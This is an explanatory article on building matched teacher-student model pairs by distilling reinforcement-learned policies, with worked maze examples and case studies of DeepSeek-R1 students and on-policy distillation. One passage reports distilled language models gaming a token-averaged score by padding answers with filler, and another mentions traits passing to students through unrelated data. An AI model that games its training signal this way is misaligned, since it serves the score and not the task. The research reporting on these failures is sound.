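# Matched model pairs: distilling reinforcement-learned policies into imitation-trained students

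## Why build two models that behave alike but learned from different signals

Reinforcement learning and supervised learning are two ways to train a neural network to act. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, receives a score for the results, and learns to score higher. In supervised learning, it receives the right output for each input and learns to come closer to it. Engineers often train one network by reinforcement learning and then train a second to copy what the first one does. If the copying goes well, the two networks act almost identically, although one learned from scores and the other from examples. Such pairs are useful for studying whether a trained network carries a trace of how it learned.

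An agent in a small maze can turn left, turn right or go straight on at every junction. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move at each junction. In practice the rule is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights. A *rollout* is one complete walk from the entrance until the agent finds the exit or runs out of time.

A trainer could let the agent wander and give it 1 point for every walk that ends at the exit and 0 for every other walk. This score is a *reward signal*. It rates what the agent did but doesn't specify what it should have done. Or the trainer could put up a sign with the correct turn at every junction. The agent then learns from an *error signal*, the gap between its output and a given target. This kind of supervised learning is called *imitation* when the targets are another agent's actions, and *distillation* when that other agent is a model.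 The *teacher* is the model that learned from reward, and the *student* is the model that learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich illustrate the difference between the two kinds of learning with a person looking for mobile phone reception. The signal bars show how good the reception is where the person is standing, but not which way to walk. In the supervised version, someone would name the good spots. Barto and Dietterich add that any supervised task can easily be converted into a reward task by treating a small error as a large reward, but the reverse is impossible in general because the right answers aren't available. In distillation, the teacher has already done the searching, so its actions can serve as the answers.

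Neuroscientists make the same distinction between reward-based and error-based learning, and they can tell the two apart with a reaching task. A person reaches for a target while a display shows the hand mirrored to the other side of it. Someone who lands too far left sees a miss to the right, corrects further left, and gets worse. *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa* (Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022) tested three families of reinforcement learning algorithm on this task, and all three kept improving. The simplest did so because mirroring leaves the distance to the target, and hence the reward, unchanged. The test requires changing the feedback during learning, so it can't be used on a finished model.

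The maze vocabulary applies easily to language models. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, so a full response is a rollout.

### One update rule for both signals

The two kinds of training look less different once written down. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, express a broad class of training updates as

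$$g=\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of actions before it. Moving the weights along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t)$ makes action $y_t$ more likely. The coefficient $a_t$ scales this update, and a negative $a_t$ makes the action less likely.

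In reinforcement learning, $a_t$ comes from the reward. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), runs several rollouts from the same starting point, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the agent walks the maze eight times and finds the exit twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful walk gets a coefficient of about +1.73 and each failed walk about −0.58. Every turn gets the coefficient of its walk, so a pointless detour on the way to the exit gets +1.73 and a good turn in a failed walk gets −0.58. It takes many walks for useful turns to average a higher coefficient than useless ones.

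In imitation, $y_t$ is the target itself and $a_t$ is always 1. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) lists supervised training in this form beside the reward-based methods. If the agent gives left, right and straight the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the sign reads "left", the update for a standard output layer pushes the raw scores of the three moves by +0.8, −0.7 and −0.1. These numbers are the error, target minus output, and they shrink to zero as the output approaches the target. A reinforcement learning update contains the same expression, except that the move the agent tried takes the target's place and the reward-based coefficient multiplies the whole expression.

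The reinforcement-learning and imitation updates are the same when a successful rollout gets a coefficient of 1 and a failed one gets 0, because the agent is then imitating its own successes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models this way, called the method "1–0 Reinforce", and described it as equivalent to sampling from the model and doing supervised training on the correct answers. No one could tell from a single such update whether it came from reward or from imitating a fixed file of the same answers. The two methods differ in who produced the answers and whether the model produces new ones as it changes.

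The two versions of distillation differ on this point. In *off-policy distillation*, the student trains on rollouts that the teacher generated. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the rollouts and the teacher scores them step by step. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, a token's score depends on the gap between the log-probabilities that the teacher and student assign to it, so $a_t$ varies within a rollout. A reward for the final answer instead gives every token in the rollout the same coefficient.

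### Measuring how far apart two policies are

To call two policies alike, one needs a distance between them. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it has a direction. With $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines

$$\text{forward KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right],\qquad \text{reverse KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

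Forward KL averages over the teacher's choices, reverse KL over the student's. Both are zero when the two policies are identical, but they punish different mistakes. Imagine a junction where left and right lead to the exit equally fast and straight on is a dead end. The teacher goes left or right with probability 0.49 each and straight on with 0.02. Two imperfect students compare with it as follows:

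| Student | Left | Right | Straight | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always goes left | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Picks at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The random student is much closer to the teacher under forward KL, because it covers both of the teacher's routes, but the one-route student is closer under reverse KL, because it rarely does anything the teacher would avoid. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) shows the same effect by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with more than one peak. Forward KL spreads the curve over the peaks, while reverse KL places it on one of them. A claim that a student is "within 0.1 KL" of its teacher therefore means little without the direction.

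Ordinary imitation minimises forward KL, since the teacher's own randomness is a constant that training cannot change.

### The identification problem

A *training-signal diagnostic* is a test that infers from a finished model whether it learned from reward or from error. The idea has a forerunner in neuroscience, where researchers cannot observe the brain's learning rule directly. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise an artificial network's learning rule from statistics of its weights and activations. In *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces*, Portes and colleagues (2022) told supervised learning apart from reinforcement learning by how a network's activity changes. Both groups had measurements taken during learning, whereas a diagnostic for finished models has the final model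 and, at best, the checkpoint from which training started.

Suppose a classifier perfectly separates twenty reward-trained models from twenty imitation-trained ones. The reward-trained models may also be better at mathematics, write longer answers, or have been trained on more examples, and the classifier could be relying on any of these differences. This is an identification problem, because as long as training signal and behaviour vary together, the classifier's success does not show which of the two it detects.

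One example is the finding, reported by several research groups, that "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation training for language models. If the training signals caused this difference, poor performance outside the training domain would be a fair sign of imitation. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, checked whether the comparison had been fair. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, which raised its average on five mathematics tests from 42.7 to 50.9 and its average on twelve general reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. They then fine-tuned the original model on 14,512 correct answers from the reward-trained model, one per problem.

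This student matched its teacher on mathematics, with a published average score of 51.3, but their scores differed elsewhere. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the teacher scored 45.7 and the student 19.4. Another student, which learned from the larger model Qwen3-14B, scored 1.1. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question, so 1.1 is far below the score expected from random guessing, and that student probably failed to give its answers in the form the grader expected. A diagnostic could detect a formatting habit like that very accurately without detecting anything about reward.

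The slogan did not hold under more equal conditions. Reinforcement learning had used eight rollouts per problem and the students one. When Hou and colleagues gave supervised training as many correct rollouts as reinforcement learning had produced (about 39,000), most of the gap in general reasoning closed. When they added about 98,000 incorrect rollouts to match the total, supervised training did as well as reinforcement learning or better. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) likewise traces many of the reported weaknesses of supervised fine-tuning to restricted training data. These results concern average scores, and two models can reach the same average while answering quite differently, but they are enough to rule out weak generalisation as a way to identify imitation-trained models.

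### What a matched pair removes and what it leaves

Distillation addresses this problem more directly than collecting many models and hoping their differences cancel out. A *matched pair* is a teacher and a student that behave alike within a stated tolerance but learned from different signals. If the two act alike, a diagnostic that still separates them cannot be relying on differences in skill or habit. The student can also start from the same checkpoint as the teacher did (*shared starting weights*), so that the diagnostic cannot rely on different starting points either.

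In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) took agents that had learned Atari video games by reinforcement learning and trained new, much smaller networks to play at the same level. They wanted compact networks, and single networks that could handle several games. Shenfeld and colleagues came closer to a matched pair in a small experiment with images of digits. They trained a student on the outputs of a reward-trained teacher, and it matched the teacher, within noise, on both the new task and an older task that training might have damaged. Whether a pair counts as matched depends on which tasks are tested. Hou and colleagues' student would pass as a match on mathematics but fail badly on MMLU-Pro.

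Matching the student more closely to the teacher doesn't solve a deeper problem, which is that reward shaped everything the student copied, even though the student never received a reward. Suppose the maze teacher hugs the left-hand wall because walks that did so happened to reach the exit and the extra distance wasn't penalized. A faithful student hugs the wall too. A diagnostic that attributes the student's wall-hugging to reward is wrong about how the student learned but right about where the habit came from. Filtering the visible habit out of the examples may not fix this, because a student can acquire a teacher's trait even from data with no meaningful connection to that trait (*hidden trait transmission*).

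"Was this model shaped by reward?" therefore runs together at least three facts that a diagnostic might detect. One is the last training signal, meaning whether the final updates used a score or a target. Another is the origin of the behaviour: what first selected it, perhaps in a different model. The remaining one is the source of the training data, that is, whether the model learned from its own rollouts or from someone else's. Zhao and colleagues sort training methods in a similar spirit, keeping the question of who produced the rollouts apart from the question of how the training signal attaches to them. The facts combine differently from one kind of model to the next:

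| Model | Last training signal | Origin of the behaviour | Source of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained teacher | Reward | Reward | Its own rollouts |
| Student, off-policy distillation | Error | Reward, by way of the teacher | The teacher's rollouts |
| Student, on-policy distillation | Error | Reward, by way of the teacher | Its own rollouts |
| Model trained on human demonstrations | Error | Human choices | People's actions |

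The simplest matched pair is the teacher and a student trained by off-policy distillation. Their behaviour has the same origin, but they differ in both the last training signal and the source of the data. If a diagnostic labels the teacher "reward" and this student "error", it may be detecting the signal, or only whether a model was trained on its own outputs or another model's. A student trained by on-policy distillation helps to separate these explanations, because it learned from its own rollouts without a reward. If a diagnostic instead labels the teacher and both students "reward", and the model trained on human demonstrations "error", it is probably tracking where the behaviour came from. That could be worth knowing, but it is not evidence about the signal that last changed the weights.

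## How a student is trained to copy a reinforcement-learned teacher

Copying a policy takes six steps. The choices made in several of them determine whether the result is a matched pair or just a useful small model.

1. Train the teacher by reinforcement learning, pick one checkpoint and freeze it.
2. Choose the situations to learn from. Usually the teacher runs for a while and the trainer stores every situation it meets.
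3. Record the teacher's response to each situation, which can be the action it took or the probabilities it gave to all the actions.
4. Choose the student's network and its starting weights.
5. Fit the student by adjusting its weights until its outputs come close to the recorded ones.
6. Run the student, collect the situations it reaches on its own, have the frozen teacher label them as in step 3, and train again with these included.

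The task's reward plays no direct part after step 1, and a matched pair requires this. Many practical pipelines use the reward again at the end. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distilled three reward-trained controllers for a humanoid robot into one student, then fine-tuned the student by reinforcement learning, which they found vital for handling new motions. The finished student has learned from both imitation and reward, so only the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning could be the imitation-trained half of a pair.

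### Recorded actions or full probabilities

Write $q(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the teacher gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $p_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the student's, and $D$ for the set of recorded situations. The two kinds of record lead to two losses:

$$L_{\text{actions}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid s)\big],\qquad L_{\text{probabilities}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\sum_a q(a\mid s)\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p_\theta(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

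The loss on the teacher's action probabilities is the forward KL divergence. Training on recorded actions also minimises this divergence on average, so with unlimited data both methods lead to the same student. With limited data the methods can behave quite differently, because each recorded action is a single draw from the distribution that the recorded probabilities give in full.

Suppose the maze teacher, at one junction, goes left with probability 0.80, right with 0.15 and straight on with 0.05. The student's probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Both go left most of the time, so a comparison of their favourite moves would find no difference. The KL divergences do:

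$$\text{forward: } 0.80\ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.90}+0.15\ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.08}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.02}\approx 0.046$$

$$\text{reverse: } 0.90\ln\tfrac{0.90}{0.80}+0.08\ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.15}+0.02\ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.05}\approx 0.037$$

The student puts too much probability on going left. Training should correct this, but whether it does depends on the target. For a standard output layer, the table shows which way an update pushes each move's raw score on average.

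| | Left | Right | Straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Student's probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Push under forward KL | −0.100 | +0.070 | +0.030 |
| Push under reverse KL | −0.072 | +0.053 | +0.019 |
| Push with the teacher's top action as the only target | +0.100 | −0.080 | −0.020 |

Training on recorded actions produces the forward KL row only on average. The recorded action is "left" four times in five, and each of those updates makes the student even more confident in "left". The rarer recordings of "right" and "straight" produce much larger updates in the opposite direction, so the student's confidence falls over many visits.

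If the trainer records only the teacher's most probable action, the student never gets those corrections and shifts towards going left every time. It then no longer has the teacher's policy, though it may well play better if "straight" is a bad move, because the teacher goes straight one move in twenty.

At this junction forward and reverse KL push in the same directions, but the sizes of their pushes differ greatly once the student has nearly dropped an action. If the student gave "straight" a probability of 0.0001, forward KL would still push its score up by about 0.05, while reverse KL would push it up by only about 0.0006, because reverse KL weights each action by the student's own probability. This is why the student that nearly always went left looked better under reverse KL in the earlier example. *Muted Distillation* (2026) calls this tendency mode-seeking. A trainer who wants the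 student to keep the teacher's rare behaviour therefore has a reason to use forward KL.

In 2015, Rusu and colleagues trained students to copy Atari agents that didn't output probabilities. These teachers were deep Q-networks, which predict the total future reward of each action (its Q-value) and take the action with the highest prediction. The researchers compared three targets for the student: the top action, the Q-values themselves, and probabilities computed from the Q-values with a softmax function. They set the softmax temperature low, at 0.01, so that small differences in value became large differences in probability. For instance, two actions worth 10.00 and 10.02 get probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.88.

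On the game Breakout, students with the same architecture as the teacher reached 34% of its score when they copied Q-values, 78% when they copied the top action and 95% when they copied the probabilities. The Q-value students failed even though training reduced their error. The difference between 10.00 and 10.02 produces a squared error of only 0.0004, but it is enough to reverse the choice of action.

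On another game, Q\*bert, the student trained on probabilities scored 155% of its teacher's score. Rusu and colleagues wanted strong players, so this was a success for them, but a student that far above its teacher must be playing differently, so the two fail as a matched pair. The experimenters also constructed the target probabilities using a softmax, so a small KL divergence would show that the student had learned the softmax, and only indirectly that it played like its teacher.

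Language-model students are usually trained on the teacher's text rather than its full probabilities, because text takes far less storage. Text takes one number per token, whereas full probabilities take one number per vocabulary entry per token. For the training set of DeepSeek-R1's students, described below, that would mean over 400 trillion numbers with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Text also works when teacher and student divide words into tokens differently, while comparing probabilities directly requires a shared vocabulary. However, the same long stretch of text almost never occurs twice, so at nearly every point the student gets only one sample from the teacher's distribution and has to estimate the rest from similar passages.

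### Who should generate the rollouts

In Rusu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher generated all the rollouts. This is the simplest arrangement, but the student gets no instruction in situations that only its own mistakes would lead to, so small errors can compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had published a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student first imitates the teacher's rollouts. It then acts, alone or taking turns with the teacher, and the trainer stores the situations that come up. The teacher labels each one with the action it would have taken, the student trains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

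When a student in the maze wanders into a dead end, DAgger trains it on the actions the teacher would take to get out, although the teacher itself never goes there. The method needs a teacher that can supply actions for thousands of unfamiliar situations. This is tedious for a human expert but easy for a frozen network, which is one reason reinforcement-learned teachers suit the method well.

*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of generating rollouts on 1,000 random grid mazes, using teachers trained by reinforcement learning. The students stored a separate set of probabilities for every square, so generalisation between squares played no role. When the student generated the rollouts, it reached the teacher's full performance in about a third of the steps it needed with teacher rollouts, and about a tenth of the steps it needed with random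 movement. Student rollouts also led the student to match the teacher more closely in squares that neither policy often visits. The advantage shrank as the teacher's behaviour became more random, presumably because a more random teacher visits more of the maze.

Training on teacher rollouts gave the best result on one measure, the KL averaged over the squares that the teacher visits. Czarnecki and colleagues called this criterion artificial because a student normally has to act for itself. It is less artificial for matched pairs, because an experimenter who plans to run a diagnostic on the teacher's rollouts needs the two policies to agree there as well. A student trained only on its own rollouts might match the teacher less closely in those situations.

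### Filtering and starting weights

Trainers often discard rollouts in which the teacher failed. This sounds like harmless cleaning, but it changes the policy that the student copies. If the teacher answers a problem correctly with probability $c$, the filtered data follow the distribution

$$q_{\text{filtered}}(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}q(y\mid x)/c & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

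A student that learned the filtered policy perfectly would have a reverse KL of $-\ln c$ from its teacher, or 0.69 for a problem that the teacher solves half the time. The forward KL would be infinite, since the student would never produce the teacher's wrong answers. No real student learns the filtered policy perfectly, but better training brings it closer to that policy and further from the teacher's. Problems that the teacher never solves do not appear in the data.

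Filtering also lets reward influence the student's data a second time, because the check that scored the teacher's answers now selects the student's examples. The student still trains on an error signal. For a clean pair, the trainer can either keep the teacher's failed answers, or filter them out and report the success rate alongside the KL divergence.

The student can start from random weights, as in the Atari work, or from the checkpoint where the teacher's reinforcement learning began, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. It can also start from an unrelated pretrained model, which is common when a company wants a smaller version of a large system. Only shared starting weights allow a direct comparison of how reinforcement learning and imitation changed the same network, but they also make it easier for hidden traits to pass from teacher to student.

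### An air-hockey goalkeeper and its students

In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) carried out all six steps on a simulated robot arm that defends an air-hockey goal. Each episode is a single shot. The policy receives the positions of the arm and the puck 50 times a second and chooses where to move the mallet. At some point the puck's position disappears from the input for up to 400 milliseconds, and the policy has to keep defending from memory.

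The teacher was a DreamerV3 agent, which learns a model of its surroundings and keeps a running internal summary of what it has observed. It trained for a million steps with rewards of +1 for a save, −1 for a goal and +0.2 for first touching the puck. Fan and Obst froze the checkpoint at 700,000 steps, which had the best save rate on 1,125 validation episodes. They then ran it without randomness and recorded 20,000 episodes containing 713,257 transitions, or about 36 decisions per episode.

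A mallet position is a pair of continuous numbers, so there is no list of actions with probabilities to match. The students learned to minimise the squared distance between their command and the teacher's. This loss is closely related to the KL losses, because for two one-dimensional normal distributions with the same fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, KL in either direction equals the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. The students had no access to the reward, the true position of a hidden puck or the teacher's internal state.

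To find out what kind of memory the task requires, Fan and Obst trained seven families of students that differed in their memory, with five random seeds each. Some shots came in pairs in which the puck vanishes at almost the same point but then heads for opposite sides of the goal. When the puck vanishes, a student without memory receives the same input for both shots and has to respond the same way, so it can't copy the teacher at that moment however long it trains.

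A pilot student trained only to imitate the teacher's episodes saved only 67.1% of shots, even when the puck stayed visible. In a separate check, Fan and Obst measured how far the situations in an episode were from the nearest training example. The 95th-percentile distance was 16.8 times as large in student-controlled episodes as in teacher-controlled ones.

Fan and Obst therefore added one DAgger-style round. For each family, the five trained students played 4,000 episodes each, and the teacher labelled every step of these 20,000 episodes. The teacher's choices depend on its earlier observations, so it had to follow each episode from the beginning, with the student's observations and previous commands as input. They then discarded the first students and trained five new ones per family from scratch on both sets of episodes.

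After the correction, a student with the pilot's architecture and seed saved 98.7% of shots with the puck visible. This result covers only one architecture and one seed, and the correction also added episodes, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, the measured distance suggests that the pilot mainly lacked training in situations its own actions had led to.

The final test used 225 shots that Fan and Obst had held back until all the students were finished. With the puck hidden for 400 milliseconds, the teacher saved 98.2%, and the five families with a recurrent memory saved between 97.8% and 98.8%. A family that received the last ten puck observations saved 86.0%, and the memoryless family saved 44.4%. So the same recipe and teacher episodes produced both near-perfect and very poor copies, depending on whether the network could represent the teacher's policy.

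The recurrent students differ from the teacher under harder conditions, though they otherwise seem to match it very well. When the puck disappeared for 500 milliseconds, the teacher saved 82.2% of the 45 shots that weren't part of a look-alike pair. Students with the simplest, purely linear memory saved 71.1%, and students with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a standard memory network, saved 73.8%. With a 400-millisecond gap and random error of 5 millimetres in the visible puck positions, the GRU students' save rate fell to 92.9%, while the linear students' rate stayed at 98.5% and the teacher's was 96.0%. Fan and Obst note that similar save rates don't establish equivalence, which they hadn't set out to test.

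These pairs would also need one more control before they could test a diagnostic. Every student has a different architecture from the teacher and started from its own random weights, so a method that examines weights could tell student from teacher without detecting anything about reward. Training a student with the teacher's policy architecture on the same 40,000 episodes would remove much of that difference.

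### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best-known students of a reinforcement-learned language model are the six that DeepSeek released with its reasoning model R1. Their training history, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is more complicated than the common description of them as R1 copied into smaller networks, which matters to anyone who wants to use the models as matched pairs.

DeepSeek applied GRPO to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with rewards from fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then selected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style, and used the rewrites to fine-tune V3-Base. It then trained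 the fine-tuned model with reinforcement learning.

The checkpoint at the end of that stage produced most of the students' training data. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each problem, kept only the correct ones, and removed those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. About 200,000 more, on subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation, came from the pipeline for an older model, DeepSeek-V3. The final set had 804,745 samples, averaging 5,355 tokens each.

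DeepSeek used this set twice. It fine-tuned the six students on it for two to three epochs (passes through the data), without reinforcement learning. To produce the final R1, it went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned that on the same set, and then applied a second stage of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of the model, also reports the restart from V3-Base. The students' reasoning data therefore came from an intermediate checkpoint, not from the final R1, which was itself trained on that data.

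DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, directly by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. One of the six students started from the same base model, which allows a comparison that isn't possible with R1. The scores below are percentages on two mathematics tests (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), a test of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench).

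| Model | Starting weights | Last training signal | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reward | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Error | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | Reward | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

DeepSeek concluded that a small model gains more from a strong teacher than from its own reinforcement learning, at least at this scale of training. The table is less encouraging for matched pairs. R1 and its 32B student are within three points on MATH-500, but they are about nine points apart on science and programming, and they differ in size and starting weights. The two models that share starting weights are 25.6 points apart on AIME.

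The weights of Qwen2.5-32B-Zero and the distilled student are hard to compare, even though both models started from Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B-Zero with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and began the distillation at $6\times10^{-5}$, thirty times higher. If the student's weights had moved further, the higher learning rate would be as plausible an explanation as the training signal. A proper pair would use Qwen2.5-32B-Zero as the teacher and train a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B on its unfiltered responses. None of DeepSeek's six released students was trained this way.

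The six students are still useful as examples of models post-trained from a public base without a reward. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied two of them alongside a model trained directly by reinforcement learning. But "without a reward" describes only DeepSeek's own training. The 70B student, for instance, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained.

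### On-policy distillation in language models

In all the methods so far, the student ends up fitting a stored set of examples. On-policy distillation does away with the stored set, because the student writes new responses after each update and the teacher scores those token by token. The usual objective is the reverse KL at each point of the student's own responses:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

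On-policy distillation is like DAgger with a fresh batch of student rollouts for every update. According to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student determines where it receives supervision, and the teacher supplies the target there.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) lists three ways to compute the divergence. The trainer can compare the two models' probabilities over the entire vocabulary, over the few tokens the student considers most likely, or only for the token the student wrote. Comparing the entire vocabulary is exact but takes a lot of computation. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses the student's top 16 tokens, which ignores rare tokens. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), comparing only the written token is the most widely used method.

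In that version each token gets the score

$$\Delta_t=\log q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which is positive if the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. In the maze example, "left" scores −0.118, "right" +0.629 and "straight" +0.916. The student goes left 90% of the time, so its average score is −0.037, the reverse KL with its sign changed. A higher average score is the same thing as a smaller divergence.

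The trainer can now use this score in place of the reward-based coefficient in a reinforcement learning program. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) does this with a standard reinforcement learning loss, and *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls the score a dense reward, meaning one for every token. This looks like reinforcement learning, which raises the question of whether a student trained this way is still an example of learning from error.

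At a single junction, the arithmetic shows that the answer is yes. Multiplying each move's score by the update that makes the move more likely, then averaging over the student's own choices, gives −0.072, +0.053 and +0.019, the reverse KL row of the table above. A program that compared the full distributions, with no sampling and nothing called a reward, would compute the same numbers. Like an error, the score also becomes zero for every move once the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. With a reward for reaching the exit, by contrast, GRPO keeps giving walks nonzero coefficients as long as some succeed and others fail.

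Over a whole rollout the answer depends on a detail of the implementation. Let $\ell(\tau,\theta)$ be the total gap between student and teacher along a rollout $\tau$. Czarnecki and colleagues split the gradient of its average into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[\ell(\tau,\theta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\tau,\theta)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[\ell(\tau,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

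The term with $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ corrects the student in the situations it reached. The term with $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ changes which situations it reaches by making rollouts with a large gap less likely. This second term has the form of a reinforcement learning update with $-\ell$ as the reward. A maze student trained with both terms could reduce its loss by copying the teacher better at a difficult junction or by avoiding that junction.

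Many implementations keep only the correction. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, for example, treats the student's texts as fixed during each update. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that for the common forward version of the loss, the correction alone isn't the gradient of any function. It still converges to the teacher's policy in simple settings with a separate entry for each situation, but it can cycle forever if the trainer adds the environment's reward. Including the steering term makes part of the update reinforcement learning, even though the reward measures only agreement with the teacher. Someone who builds a matched pair should therefore record whether the student was trained with that term or learned only from error on its own rollouts.

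On-policy distillation can also fail in ways familiar from reinforcement learning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained small Qwen3 models on mathematics and saw the average score rise while accuracy fell. Responses grew until they hit the length limit in some runs and shrank to a confident opening phrase in others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to averaging scores over tokens. A wrong solution with a total score of −30 over 100 tokens averages −0.3, but adding 900 tokens of filler that score zero raises the average to −0.03. This resembles a reinforcement-learned agent exploiting a badly designed reward, yet it happened without any reward for correct answers. A diagnostic based on such exploitation as a sign of reward-based training would mislabel these students.

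The same experiments show that a strong teacher can produce a poor copy. The strongest teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, but its 1.7-billion-parameter student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues found that this teacher gave higher scores to the student's wrong solutions than to its correct ones. The best student learned from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, also trained with GRPO, whose scores were also misleading at first but became informative during training. These results come from one family of small models and one subject, but they are a reason to check each on-policy student against its teacher before calling the two a matched pair.

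Some publicly available models have already been trained this way. Qwen3-8B, which Yamaguchi and colleagues also examined, skipped the reinforcement learning stages that its much larger teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, had completed. It learned first from the teacher's rollouts, then from its own rollouts with the teacher's corrections. If a diagnostic labels Qwen3-8B "reward", testing the checkpoint between the two phases would help show whether the switch to its own rollouts caused that label.

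## How to check that teacher and student behave alike

A low loss at the end of training doesn't make a student a match for its teacher, because the loss covers only the situations in the training data. Experimenters can compare the two models' behaviour at five levels, from the least demanding to the most:

1. Equal average score on a set of tasks.
2. The same preferred action in each situation.
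3. The same action probabilities in the situations that the teacher's rollouts reach.
4. The same action probabilities in the situations that the student's rollouts reach.
5. The same behaviour in situations that neither model normally reaches.

A pair can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Suppose the maze's entrance offers two equally fast routes to the exit, and the teacher goes left 90% of the time. A student that goes right 90% of the time matches the teacher's average score but not its most common choice. A student that goes left 60% of the time matches both, but goes right four times as often as the teacher.

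Checks on teacher rollouts and on student rollouts can disagree because real students match their teachers only approximately. If a student had exactly the teacher's probabilities wherever the teacher goes, it would never end up anywhere else, and the two checks would always agree. But suppose a longer maze has 100 junctions in a row, each with a side corridor that the teacher never enters. The student turns into a corridor at 1% of junctions and then wanders there for the rest of the episode, whereas the teacher would walk straight back out. This student makes the wrong choice at 1% of steps on teacher rollouts, but at about 37% of steps on its own 100-step rollouts.

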